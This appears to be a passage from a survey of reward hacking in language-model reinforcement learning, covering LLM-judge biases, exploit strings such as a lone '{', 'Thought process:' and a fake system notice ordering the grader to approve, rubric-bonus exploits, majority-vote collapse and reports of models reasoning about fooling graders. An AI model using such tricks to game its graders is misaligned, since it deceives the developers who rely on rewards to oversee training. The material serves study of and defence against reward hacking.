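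LLM judges from 2024 and early 2025 accepted more wrong answers when the answers claimed to be correct. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether programs were correct, without giving them tests or a reference solution. Adding the comment "correct code" to wrong Java programs raised the share accepted from 15 to 35 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 37 to 49 percent for GPT-4o. Claude also accepted more of the correct programs when they had the comment, so its accuracy over equal numbers of correct and wrong programs fell only from 73 to 72 percent, even though its false-positive rate more than doubled. Comments claiming that an expert had written the code had much smaller effects.

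Judges differ in their preference for length, so a developer has to test the particular judge in use. *Judging the Judges* (2026) padded answers without improving them and found that the Gemini and Llama judges preferred the longer version, Claude preferred the shorter one, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. All of them usually chose the longer answer when it was more complete. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that see images, as a judge of driving traces does, and found that wordiness distorted their verdicts more than the order of the answers did.

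Reading a judge's explanations is a poor way to find out what influences its choices. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached irrelevant labels to pairs of answers and then swapped them. When they labelled one answer as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), swapping the labels changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points on factual questions. None of its written justifications mentioned the dates. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned the dates in about half of theirs, but their choices shifted by a similar amount.

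### Judges of reasoning

Showing a judge the policy's reasoning gives it more evidence but also more persuasive text. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared judges that saw only an answer with judges that also saw the reasoning behind it, all without a reference answer. On one set of factual questions where 77 percent of the answers were wrong, Qwen3-8B accepted about half of the wrong answers when it saw them alone and 86 percent of them when it also saw the reasoning.

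The same change cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance of wrong answers from about 29 to 8 percent, so the model could evidently use the reasoning to find mistakes. But it also rejected 44 percent of right answers, up from 9 percent. Every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, which was stronger than the other models whose reasoning Tu and colleagues used.

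To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues interrupted the flow of the reasoning by inserting true but irrelevant facts. Nearly all the judges became more likely to reject the answer, and even more likely when the insertions were false. Fluency and accuracy therefore both affected the verdicts, and a policy could improve fluency without improving accuracy.

Mathematical proofs are a stricter test because the judge has to grade the argument itself. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that a judge without a reference solution or marking scheme overscored the weakest proofs (true scores of 0 to 2) by an average of 1.7 points. Sixteen of the 20 largest disagreements involved proofs with sophisticated presentation but basic logical errors. *RefGrader* (2025) found that models were similarly lenient towards incomplete outlines when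 they graded each proof in a single pass.

Grading the same proof repeatedly doesn't necessarily correct a judge's error. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) describes a proof that the human grader gave 5 points. The judge gave it 7 in all 16 attempts, so averaging or majority voting could not have recovered the right grade. The usual problem on that benchmark was consistent over-grading rather than random error.

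*C2-Faith* (2026) tested judges on traces in which researchers had either replaced a step with one that didn't follow from the earlier steps or deleted intermediate steps. The judges were much worse at locating a bad step than at detecting that one existed, and they systematically overestimated how complete the shortened traces were. A reward from such a judge could teach a policy to skip difficult steps. C2-Faith calls this a test of faithfulness, but it measures whether the written steps support the answer, not whether they produced it.

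Judges are sometimes too strict. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares judges with human experts on university-level proofs, found strong score inflation in combinatorics but also cases in which DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were harsher than the experts. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that LLM judges mostly lean towards accepting, but describes one reward model that accepted only 2 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39 percent of correct ones.

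### Why agreement with people is not enough

Developers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's on a sample of ordinary outputs. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Zhao and colleagues measured kappa on 500 responses that five of them had graded by hand. Qwen2.5-72B, the judge from the collapsed run, scored 0.88. GPT-4o and the smaller Master-RM both scored 0.90, although the average false-positive rate on empty phrases was 14.6 percent for GPT-4o and 0.1 percent for Master-RM.

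The two tests cover different outputs. The 500 responses came from a model answering the questions, so they were unlikely to include a bare "Thought process:". High agreement on them shows only that a judge can grade that model's normal answers. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues' audit of seven judges found balanced accuracies of 0.93 to 0.99 on a policy's own answers, yet some of the same judges accepted empty strings at high rates. Human validation of a driving judge such as Gemini has the same limitation.

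Averages can also hide a flaw that appears in the sample. QEDBENCH cites an earlier evaluation in which judges accepted more than 96 percent of correct outputs but rejected fewer than 25 percent of invalid ones. If nine in ten test outputs are correct, a judge with roughly those rates is right 89 percent of the time. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every judge of spoken answers preferred the longer of two equally good ones. One judge still ranked the systems almost as people did, with a correlation above 0.9, because the preference mattered mainly in close cases and didn't favour any one system. That bias is acceptable for a leaderboard, but in training a policy can gain a small reward for length on every close comparison.

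A hypothetical judge shows how far accuracy and safety can diverge. It gives the right verdict on 98 percent of ordinary outputs, whether they are correct or not, but accepts one empty phrase 60 percent of the time. If the policy writes that phrase once in 10,000 outputs, the judge's overall accuracy is

```
0.9999 × 0.98 + 0.0001 × 0.40 = 0.97994
```

The flaw lowers accuracy by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. A validation sample of 500 outputs has about a 5 percent chance of containing the phrase.

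Now suppose that the policy solves 20 percent of its training problems, and that each round of training makes its outputs more or less common in proportion to how often the judge accepts them. This is simpler than GRPO but pushes in the same direction. The judge accepts 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 21.2 percent, of ordinary attempts. The phrase is about 2.8 times as likely to earn the reward, so the ratio of empty phrases to ordinary attempts grows by that factor in every round. If the policy's ordinary attempts get no better, this happens:

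| Rounds of training | Outputs that are the phrase | Outputs accepted | Outputs actually correct | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 21% | 20% | 98% |
| 6 | 5% | 23% | 19% | 95% |
| 9 | 54% | 42% | 9% | 67% |
| 12 | 96% | 59% | 0.7% | 42% |

The judge is the same throughout. Its accuracy falls because the policy now writes mostly the one thing that the judge grades badly.

An audit of only 100 problems could have caught this flaw, because the judge would have accepted the phrase on about 60 of them. That acceptance rate would hold whichever policy the judge later graded. But the audit couldn't have shown that a policy would exploit the flaw. Training can't reinforce the phrase if the policy never writes it. And if the policy already solved 80 percent of its problems, the judge would accept 79 percent of its ordinary attempts, so the phrase would be rewarded less often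 and become rarer. In this example, the phrase becomes more common only if the policy solves fewer than about 60 percent of its problems.

The auditor also has to think of a phrase that fools the judge. In addition, a judge's error rates can change as the policy changes. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge without reference answers that rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent from stronger ones. According to the survey, audits on fixed outputs may therefore understate how often a policy produces errors it can exploit, although the survey found no study that had measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

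## Training experiments: which judge flaws a language model finds

Before training a small policy, Lyu and colleagues measured how often each judge accepted various kinds of bad answers and how often the policy wrote them. From these two rates, they could usually predict which flaw the policy would exploit first.

### Exposure

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on math problems with whole-number answers. An LLM judge that saw the reference answer supplied the entire reward. A rule-based checker recorded which answers were actually correct, but training did not use its verdicts.

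Lyu and colleagues tracked 14 patterns of bad answer. They took 13 from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, including a lone "{", random characters, the single word "True" and a fake system notice ordering the grader to approve. The fourteenth was "Thought process:", the phrase from Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run. For each pattern they calculated its exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded copies per training step:

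```
exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate
```

In one run, 2.1 percent of the policy's responses claimed, with no working, that its "advanced algorithms" had found the answer to be correct. The judge accepted this claim on 61 percent of problems. Each step drew 256 responses (eight attempts at each of 32 problems), so the claim's exposure, meaning the expected number of accepted responses per step, was 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or about 3.3. The policy also sometimes gave a vague assurance that some theorems proved its answer. The judge accepted this on 90 percent of problems, but it appeared in only 0.6 percent of responses, for an exposure of about 1.4. The policy exploited the claim about algorithms first, starting at step 60.

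Lyu and colleagues planted those habits because the policy, without this training, wrote the 14 patterns only 19 times in nearly 175,000 responses. At that rate, even a judge that accepted all of them would reward one about every 36 steps. To plant the habits, they fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with the patterns. They made three versions of this data, with each pattern taking up 0.3 percent of the examples in the first, 1.2 percent in the second and 4.0 percent in the third. A given judge's false-positive rate for a pattern stayed the same across the versions while the policy's habit changed, so the experiment could separate the two.

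The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Four judges each graded three policies on hard problems and on easy ones (24 runs), three more judges graded the same policies on hard problems only (9 runs), and three control runs used policies with nothing planted.

### The first flaw exploited

The policy exploited its judge in 12 of the 33 runs with planted patterns. In all 12, it exploited the pattern with the highest exposure first.

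| Measured before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploit top | Separation of exploited from unexploited patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's habit alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The last column covers the 24 runs with the original four judges. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern scores higher than an unexploited one, so 0.5 is chance level. The false-positive rate separates the two groups nearly as well as exposure does. A developer who wants only a list of dangerous patterns could get a fairly good one from an ordinary audit, but would often be wrong about which pattern the policy will exploit first.

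Patterns with higher exposure also tended to become exploits sooner. In the main runs, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became an exploit, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time it took. On Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve, a pattern with an exposure of 2 takes about 140 steps to become an exploit, and one with an exposure of 4 takes about 70.

A judge's accuracy on normal answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. Two of the judges were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, and a version of it fine-tuned for grading. The fine-tuned judge graded the policy's normal answers more accurately, with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 against the original's 0.933. But it accepted a lone "{" on 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the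 original in one.

Newer judges can have the same kind of flaw. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 85 percent of problems but almost none of the other patterns on the list. Qwen3.8-27B accepted no pattern on more than 1.5 percent of problems, so Lyu and colleagues saw no point in training a policy against it.

Six further runs tested the two factors against each other. Each used a newly fine-tuned policy with only two planted patterns, one more common and the other more likely to fool the judge. Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. Predictions based on exposure correctly identified the first exploit in all six runs and gave a correct, though wide, range of steps for when it would begin. Predictions based only on the judge's false-positive rate would have been wrong in four runs, and those based only on how common each pattern was would have been wrong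 in the other two.

### Blocking a flaw, and what comes later

A developer who discovers a flaw might ban the string that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, but the policy exploited the same pattern as before because it had never used the blocked one. In the other two, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other before the policy exploited something else.

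Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these four runs. In the fourth, it predicted the fake system notice, which the judge accepted on 30 percent of problems. But the judge already accepted 26 percent of the policy's outputs overall, so the notice earned barely more reward than an honest attempt, and the policy never adopted it.

Exposure is a much weaker predictor of which pattern the policy exploits at the end of a run. In two of the two-pattern runs, the judge accepted "{" on 69 percent of problems and "Thought process:" on 86 percent. The policy initially wrote "{" about four times as often as "Thought process:", and was exploiting "{" by step 40 in both runs. By step 300, it had switched to "Thought process:".

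The switch happens because GRPO scores each output against the others in its group. At first the judge accepted about 22 percent of outputs, so both patterns did far better than average. Once most of a group consists of "{", the average acceptance rate approaches 69 percent, and another "{" has no advantage on average, while "Thought process:" is still 17 points above the group average. In all six runs where a second exploit appeared, it had a higher false-positive rate than the first. In one run, the policy stopped producing the pattern with the higher false-positive rate before it could switch to it, and the first exploit remained.

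### Why hard problems are dangerous

Every case of exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. It had solved the easy problems five to seven times. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the problems used. In seven of these pairs, exploitation occurred only in the run on hard problems, and in none did it occur only in the run on easy problems. Some patterns did not spread on easy problems even with exposures as high as 9.4.

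The arithmetic of GRPO goes a long way towards explaining this. If the judge accepts only one output in a group of eight, an exploit, its advantage is about 2.47. (The +2.6 given earlier for the same case comes from dividing by eight instead of seven when calculating the standard deviation.) If the judge accepts six of the eight, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.463, and an exploit among the six gets only about 0.54. In general, if the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted output gets

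```
A = √( 7·(1 − q) / (8·q) )
```

In the first ten steps, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two-thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit was therefore worth about 2.6 times as much on hard problems.

Rejection costs more on easy problems too. In a group with one accepted output, a rejected exploit gets an advantage of −0.35, but in a group with six it gets −1.62. Putting gains and losses together, a pattern's average advantage is approximately

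```
(false-positive rate − q) / √( q·(1 − q) )
```

If the judge accepts a pattern 60 percent of the time and accepts 20 percent of outputs overall, the pattern's average advantage is +1.0. If the judge instead accepts 64 percent of outputs overall, the average advantage is −0.08, and training slowly removes the pattern. Multiplying the average advantage by the policy's habit gives a better score than exposure, with a separation of 0.993 compared with 0.974, mainly because it doesn't raise false alarms on easy problems.

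Switching to Dr. GRPO, which omits the division by the standard deviation, would not remove the effect. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted exploit would still get 0.77 to 0.81 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones. The hard and easy sets also mixed problem sources in different proportions, and no run used sets from a single source, so difficulty may not account for the whole gap.

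The main reason for caution about these results is that strings were planted in the fine-tuning data. None of the three control runs showed any exploitation in 300 steps, even though they used the most vulnerable judge. In the other main runs, planted strings replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would be likely to leave in by accident. The two-pattern runs are more realistic, at 3 to 3.8 percent, but they cover only three pairs of patterns and two judges. The experiments also used only one small policy, and Lyu and colleagues knew all 14 patterns in advance. A larger model may find others.

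### A better judge that made a worse reward

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, found flaws that nobody had planted in its LLM judge. Hand-written rules checked each answer first, and the judge rechecked the answers they rejected. This design is sensible because the rules almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14 percent of the right ones.

With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the second-stage judge, the policy's best average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 57.3, compared with 55.0 for rules alone. The researchers then fine-tuned this judge on about 20,000 grading examples, which produced the more accurate judge in Lyu and colleagues' comparison. Of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, the fine-tuned judge recovered 62 percent, up from 49 percent before fine-tuning.

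Training against the improved judge looked normal until about step 450. The reward then rose sharply, while GPT-4o's grades for the policy's responses fell steeply. The policy had started writing either a single character such as "{" or long gibberish. Its best score before the collapse was 55.6, barely above the score with rules alone. On general science questions, the reward and GPT-4o's grades diverged after about 200 steps. The policy's best score on a test of graduate-level science was 35.9, slightly below the 36.4 it scored before any training.

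Fine-tuning reduced the judge's acceptance of gibberish from 21 to 11 percent, but gibberish still became one of the two main exploits. Acceptance of empty symbols as a group rose only from 24 to 30 percent, while the change for "{" in Lyu and colleagues' audit was much larger. Because the group average obscures such differences, they tested the exact strings they planted.

The original judge also failed many of these tests, but the policy never exploited it. The paper suggests that the policy may not have been strong enough. Lyu and colleagues' results make it more likely that the policy did not already tend to produce outputs that fool the judge. Their much smaller policy exploited the same judge in one run, after fine-tuning had given it a habit of producing such outputs. General-Verifier fits this explanation too. It often accepted "Thought process:" in Zhao and colleagues' audit, but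 a policy trained with it here scored 57.0 and showed no sign of exploiting it.

It is less clear why this policy needed no planted habits. It generated 8,192 responses per step, or about 3.7 million by step 450, compared with 76,800 in a full run by Lyu and colleagues. A rare string had far more chances to appear, although each response also has less weight in a larger batch.

xVerify, a judge that gives its verdict without first writing out any reasoning, resisted exploitation in both sets of experiments. Its 3-billion-parameter version accepted each of the six kinds of bad answer in the paper's main comparison at most about 1 percent of the time. When it served as the second stage in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Lyu and colleagues' policy never exploited the smaller version either. *From Accuracy to Robustness* suggests that a judge's written reasoning gives exploits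 a way to influence its verdict. That would fit Raychev and colleagues' finding that judges which answered directly usually trained better policies. But xVerify also had its own training data, so the lack of written reasoning may not be why it resisted exploitation.

### Biases added on purpose

These exploits are easy to recognise because they contain no answer. With a rubric judge, the policy usually gives a real answer and adds something the judge is biased towards, so it is hard to tell how much of a rising score reflects better answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding the bias themselves. One judge scored each response against its rubric, and a second judge checked only for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever it was present. Keeping the two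 scores separate let the researchers see when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two tasks, instruction following and health questions, with a reward bonus for one of four features: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise of the response itself, or a fixed format. The policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of task and feature.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Association with good answers | Step at which exploitation began |
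|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The third column gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that a policy finds a bias sooner when the feature tends to accompany good answers, because training reinforces both together. This is plausible, but six runs are too few to rule out the simpler explanation that some features were more common to begin with. Wang and colleagues themselves suspect that the two combinations without exploitation showed none because the feature was rare, which Lyu and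 colleagues' account would also predict.

How quickly an exploit spreads seems to depend partly on how hard it is for the model to write. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the fixed format only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other three features. The format was also the only exploit that spread slowly, and changing the size of the bonus barely changed how fast it spread.

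The policy's answers got worse when it was trained with the bonus for self-praise, though in principle it could have collected the bonus and kept improving them. Training without a bonus raised the score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Self-praise was the slowest exploit to appear and the most damaging on both tasks, so a run that shows no exploit for a long time can still go badly wrong. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which another LLM compares answers, the scores of some affected policies barely fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that this LLM shared the preferences that the policies had learned to satisfy.

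They also tested whether an AI agent could use training logs to find when exploitation began, without knowing about the bonus. Their best version, which compared early and late outputs, came within 20 steps of the reference point on average. A simpler monitor that looked at each step separately missed three of the six cases. Because all six runs contained exploitation, the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

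Ordinary rubrics can cause similar problems even when no one has added a bias. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) summarises one such case from Mahmoud and colleagues. After training, the rubric judge preferred the new policy's response to the original model's on 86 percent of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78 percent. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded including specific content, such as a particular medical fact. The policy learned to include more of this content, and its answers became more complete but much less concise and somewhat less accurate. Some safety criteria required only that the response advise seeing a doctor, which a stock disclaimer satisfies.

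### What developers report

Developers of much larger models describe similar exploits, though with fewer measurements. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics (*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, 2025). The policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, especially in early stages that covered only a few skills. The reward spiked, and further training became pointless.

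To fix this, they looked through the policy's responses with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into types, and wrote a new rubric to catch them in all later stages. The published version checks whether a response starts by praising the user's question or includes praise for the response itself. A response that does either gets a score of zero, however good the rest is.

Huang and colleagues credit this rule with longer and more stable training but give no figures for the improvement. The finished model gained 5.2 points on average across seven benchmarks of writing, emotional understanding and instruction following, but lost 1.9 points on IFEval, one of the instruction-following tests. In an outside comparison, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found gains on open-ended tasks, the clearest on a newer version of Arena-Hard, and losses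 on IFEval and a second instruction-following test. Given Wang and colleagues' suspicion about Arena-Hard, the gain there is weak evidence of better answers.

Kimi K2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, judged its own responses to tasks such as creative writing by comparing them in pairs. According to DigitalOcean, its rubrics include rules against opening with praise and against justifying the response, similar to the ban at Ant Group. Moonshot added these rules to prevent reward hacking. It also added a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, and it kept retraining the judge on tasks with checkable answers during reinforcement learning.

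Both companies banned habits they had already identified. Lyu and colleagues' blocked runs suggest that such bans may only shift a policy to another exploit, though a rule that covers a whole type of behaviour should be harder to evade than a ban on one string.

Reports from 2026 describe models that reason explicitly about the grader. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog says that versions of several frontier models, saved partway through training, reasoned about what their grader would reward without any special prompting. The post cites the system cards (the safety reports that accompany a release) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 and for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-risk nonprofit, describes agents that reason about fooling the grader, sometimes after mentioning an instruction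 not to cheat. Most of its examples involve automated tests of code, where the grader is a program.

A model might think about its grader only to work out what the task requires, without exploiting it. But such thinking weakens the case for relying on exposure, which assumes that a policy finds exploits by accident, through habits a developer can measure in advance. A model that reasons about its grader could try something it had never written before training.

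## Training experiments: rewarding self-agreement and good-looking steps

Some developers let the policy supply its own reward because outside judges cost money to run and have flaws. If the policy answers a question many times and most answers agree, the shared answer is more likely than the others to be right, so training can reward agreement with it. Other methods reward confidence, or use a second model to score each reasoning step. At first, rewarding agreement can raise accuracy about as fast as rewarding correct answers. In long runs on many questions, accuracy usually falls later while the reward keeps rising.

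### Voting on the answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning), trained models on test questions without using the answers. For each question, the policy wrote 64 responses and the most common final answer became the label. GRPO then trained on 32 of the 64 with this reward:

```
r_i = 1 if answer i matches the most common answer, otherwise 0
```

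Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. On MATH-500 it rose from 46.7 to 83.4 percent, nearly matching the score of a policy trained on the true answers to the same questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

The AIME result is surprising because the initial votes were right on only 37 percent of the problems. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92 percent of the individual rewards were still correct. Suppose the true answer is 7 and eight attempts give 3, 3, 5, 9, 2, 4, 6 and 1. The most common answer is 3, so the two attempts that gave it earn a reward they shouldn't. But the other six are also wrong, and they correctly earn nothing. A weak policy with widely scattered mistakes therefore receives many correct rewards even when the vote is wrong.

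The 92 percent figure makes the voted rewards look better than they are, though. With the true label, all eight answers would earn 0 and GRPO would learn nothing from the question. With the voted label, each answer of 3 gets an advantage of about +1.7, so the policy learns only to repeat a mistake. The share of correct rewards therefore can't by itself explain why accuracy rose.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained the same model with the same reward on three larger sets of mathematics problems and tested it on other problems. With two of the training sets, the model's best accuracy matched what it reached when trained on true answers. The third set, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. With this set, test accuracy rose as fast as it did with true answers and peaked at about twice its starting level after 400 to 600 steps. It then collapsed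 as the reward jumped. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question.

Zuo and colleagues had suggested that voting mitigates reward hacking. Their short runs on small test sets gave little opportunity to see the opposite.

### How every question gets the same answer

The effect of voting on a single question is simple. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, consider a policy that trains fully against one vote, with a penalty for drifting from its previous version. If a share p of its outputs gave the majority answer before, the new share is

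```
p_new = k·p / (k·p + 1 − p),   where k = e^(1/β)
```

and β is the strength of the penalty. A real update goes only part of the way. With k = 2, an answer that starts at 40 percent rises to 57, 73, 84 and then 91 percent. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise proves that a majority-vote reward drives the policy's most likely answer to a probability of 1, and that reward hacking follows if the answer is wrong.

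Sampling more responses can't correct a majority vote when the policy's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error. A small sample may miss the policy's most likely answer, or that answer may itself be wrong. A larger sample reduces only the first kind of error. If there are two possible answers and the policy gives the right one 40 percent of the time, the vote is wrong about 65 percent of the time with three responses, 79 percent with 15, and 95 percent with 63.

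So far, each question would settle on its own favourite answer. Explaining why they all settle on the same one requires some influence between questions, which exists because one network answers them all. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models this with N yes-or-no questions. The policy's leaning on each question, measured as the log odds of "yes", has a part specific to that question and a part that shifts every question at once, such as a general preference for "yes". With three votes per question, the average training dynamics are

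```
push from one question:          F = p·(1 − p)·(2p − 1)
change in its log odds per step: η·F/N + η·λ²·(average F over all questions)
```

Here p is the probability of "yes", η is the step size, and λ is how strongly the shared part affects each question. The first term shrinks as N grows because training visits each question less often. The second doesn't, because the shared part receives the push from every question. Collapse then proceeds like this:

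1. Half the questions start at 60 percent "yes" and half at 40 percent. Their pushes are +0.048 and −0.048, which cancel, so the shared part stays where it is.
2. Random variation in the sampled answers nudges the shared part slightly towards "yes". The two halves are now at about 62 and 42 percent.
3. The pushes become +0.057 and −0.039. They no longer cancel, and the difference moves the shared part further towards "yes".
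4. This continues until the questions that favoured "no" cross 50 percent, after which their votes also push towards "yes".
5. The policy answers "yes" to everything. Every vote is unanimous and every reward is 1, but accuracy is only the share of questions whose answer happens to be "yes".

A policy that starts out confident resists this. If the two halves start at 90 and 10 percent, the same nudge makes the "no" questions push back harder than the "yes" questions push forward, and the tilt shrinks. The dangerous range runs from about 21 to 79 percent. Each question gradually sharpens its way out of that range, but with more questions this takes longer, which gives the shared tilt more time to grow. In Ding's simulations, collapse sets in when

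```
λ² · N · ln(0.096 / F₀)  exceeds about 2.6
```

where F₀ is the size of the initial push and 0.096 is its size at the edge of the dangerous range. With λ = 0.1 and questions that start at 60 percent, the limit is about 370 questions. Doubling λ lowers it to roughly 90.

He and colleagues had already found such a threshold in a real language model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on between 32 and 16,384 problems, using majority votes as the reward. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, and reward hacking appeared consistently with 512 or more. With 32 problems, the policy didn't collapse even when nearly all the initial votes were wrong. Ding built the theoretical model to explain this pattern, so the match isn't independent support for it. A better test is Ding's experiment with a small Transformer, where removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring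 it brought collapse back. But the theory's forecasts for individual runs underestimated the frequency of collapse.

Wrong votes also seem to worsen the decline once it begins. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the votes became steadily less accurate before the policy's performance dropped sharply. Training stayed stable when the researchers removed the wrong votes, although this requires knowing the true answers.

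### When the early gains are real

Shared parameters also help explain why voting works. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the updates that voted labels and true labels would produce on the same outputs from five models. They measured the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. After correcting for the random choice of questions, they found values of 0.997 to 1.013, all equal to 1 within the margin of error.

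The reason is that, at ordinary batch sizes, less than 1 percent of the change in the model's output on a question comes from that question's own gradient. The rest comes from the other questions in the batch, so a wrong label does damage mainly when many wrong labels push the model in the same direction. A hundred errors of size 1 add up to about 10 if their directions are unrelated, but to 100 if they all point the same way.

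Wilson and colleagues tested this by corrupting true labels. Flipping 20 percent of the rewards at random left the direction of the update unchanged. When they flipped the same share according to response length, the cosine between the update and the right direction fell to 0.29, and at 31 percent the update pointed slightly away from the right direction. So how often the votes are wrong matters less than whether they're wrong in a similar way.

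Some of the improvement was on problems that the policy had never trained on. After 20 steps of voting, Qwen3-4B-Base had a correct majority on 13 of 66 hard problems where its majority had been wrong, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. But voting mainly taught the policy to give on its first attempt the answer it would already have reached by vote, which is a real improvement for someone who asks a question only once. Across MATH-500, single-response accuracy rose by 24 points, compared with 26 for training on true answers. Majority accuracy among 64 responses rose only from 74.7 to 77.2 percent, whereas training on true answers raised it to 84.5 percent.

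The gains also depend on the model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 1,024 problems and found that voting produced lasting improvement only in Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved for a while on science questions but collapsed towards a single output after 500 steps. But Zuo and colleagues improved models from other families, including Llama 3.1-8B, which rose from 48.6 to 63.7 percent on MATH-500, so extra mathematical pretraining isn't strictly necessary.

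Wilson and colleagues' account and Ding's may describe the same process at different stages. Over nine training steps, the errors in successive voted updates were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine of 0.03, but they were still more aligned than under a random reward, which gave 0.001. This small shared error could be what later grows into a collapse, though nine steps are too few to tell.

Several changes to the method delay or avoid the fall. Shafayat and colleagues found that having true answers for 1 percent of the DAPO problems was enough to show when to stop training. Training was also more stable when the votes came from the original model instead of the changing policy, or when they used only the easiest third of the problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes votes across rephrased versions of each question, and its votes stayed accurate on three Qwen models where the accuracy of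 ordinary voting fell sharply. But a policy that gave every question the same answer would still agree with itself across rephrasings, so this method probably makes the collapsed state harder to reach but no less rewarding. Ding added a bonus for spreading answers evenly across the possible labels, but in the Transformer this only moved the collapse to a different pattern shared across questions, and accuracy still suffered.

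### Rewarding confidence

A confidence reward needs no vote, because it comes from the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own tokens. He and colleagues compared several versions, including these three for a response of L tokens:

```
probability:     r = p_1 · p_2 · … · p_L
token entropy:   r = −(H_1 + H_2 + … + H_L) / L
self-certainty:  r = average distance of the next-token distribution from a uniform one
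```

Here p_t is the probability the policy assigned to the token it wrote at position t, and H_t is the policy's uncertainty (entropy) over all the tokens it could have written there. The distance in the third formula is a KL divergence.

The first two formulas have loopholes. The probability reward favours short responses. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a response of ten tokens earns 0.35 and one of 50 tokens earns 0.005. The entropy reward uses an average over tokens, so a policy can raise it by adding predictable filler. If 50 tokens have an entropy of 1.0 each, adding 50 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.1 raises the reward from −1.0 to −0.55. In training, He and colleagues found that the probability reward produced overly brief answers and that the two entropy-based rewards they tested produced repetitive text.

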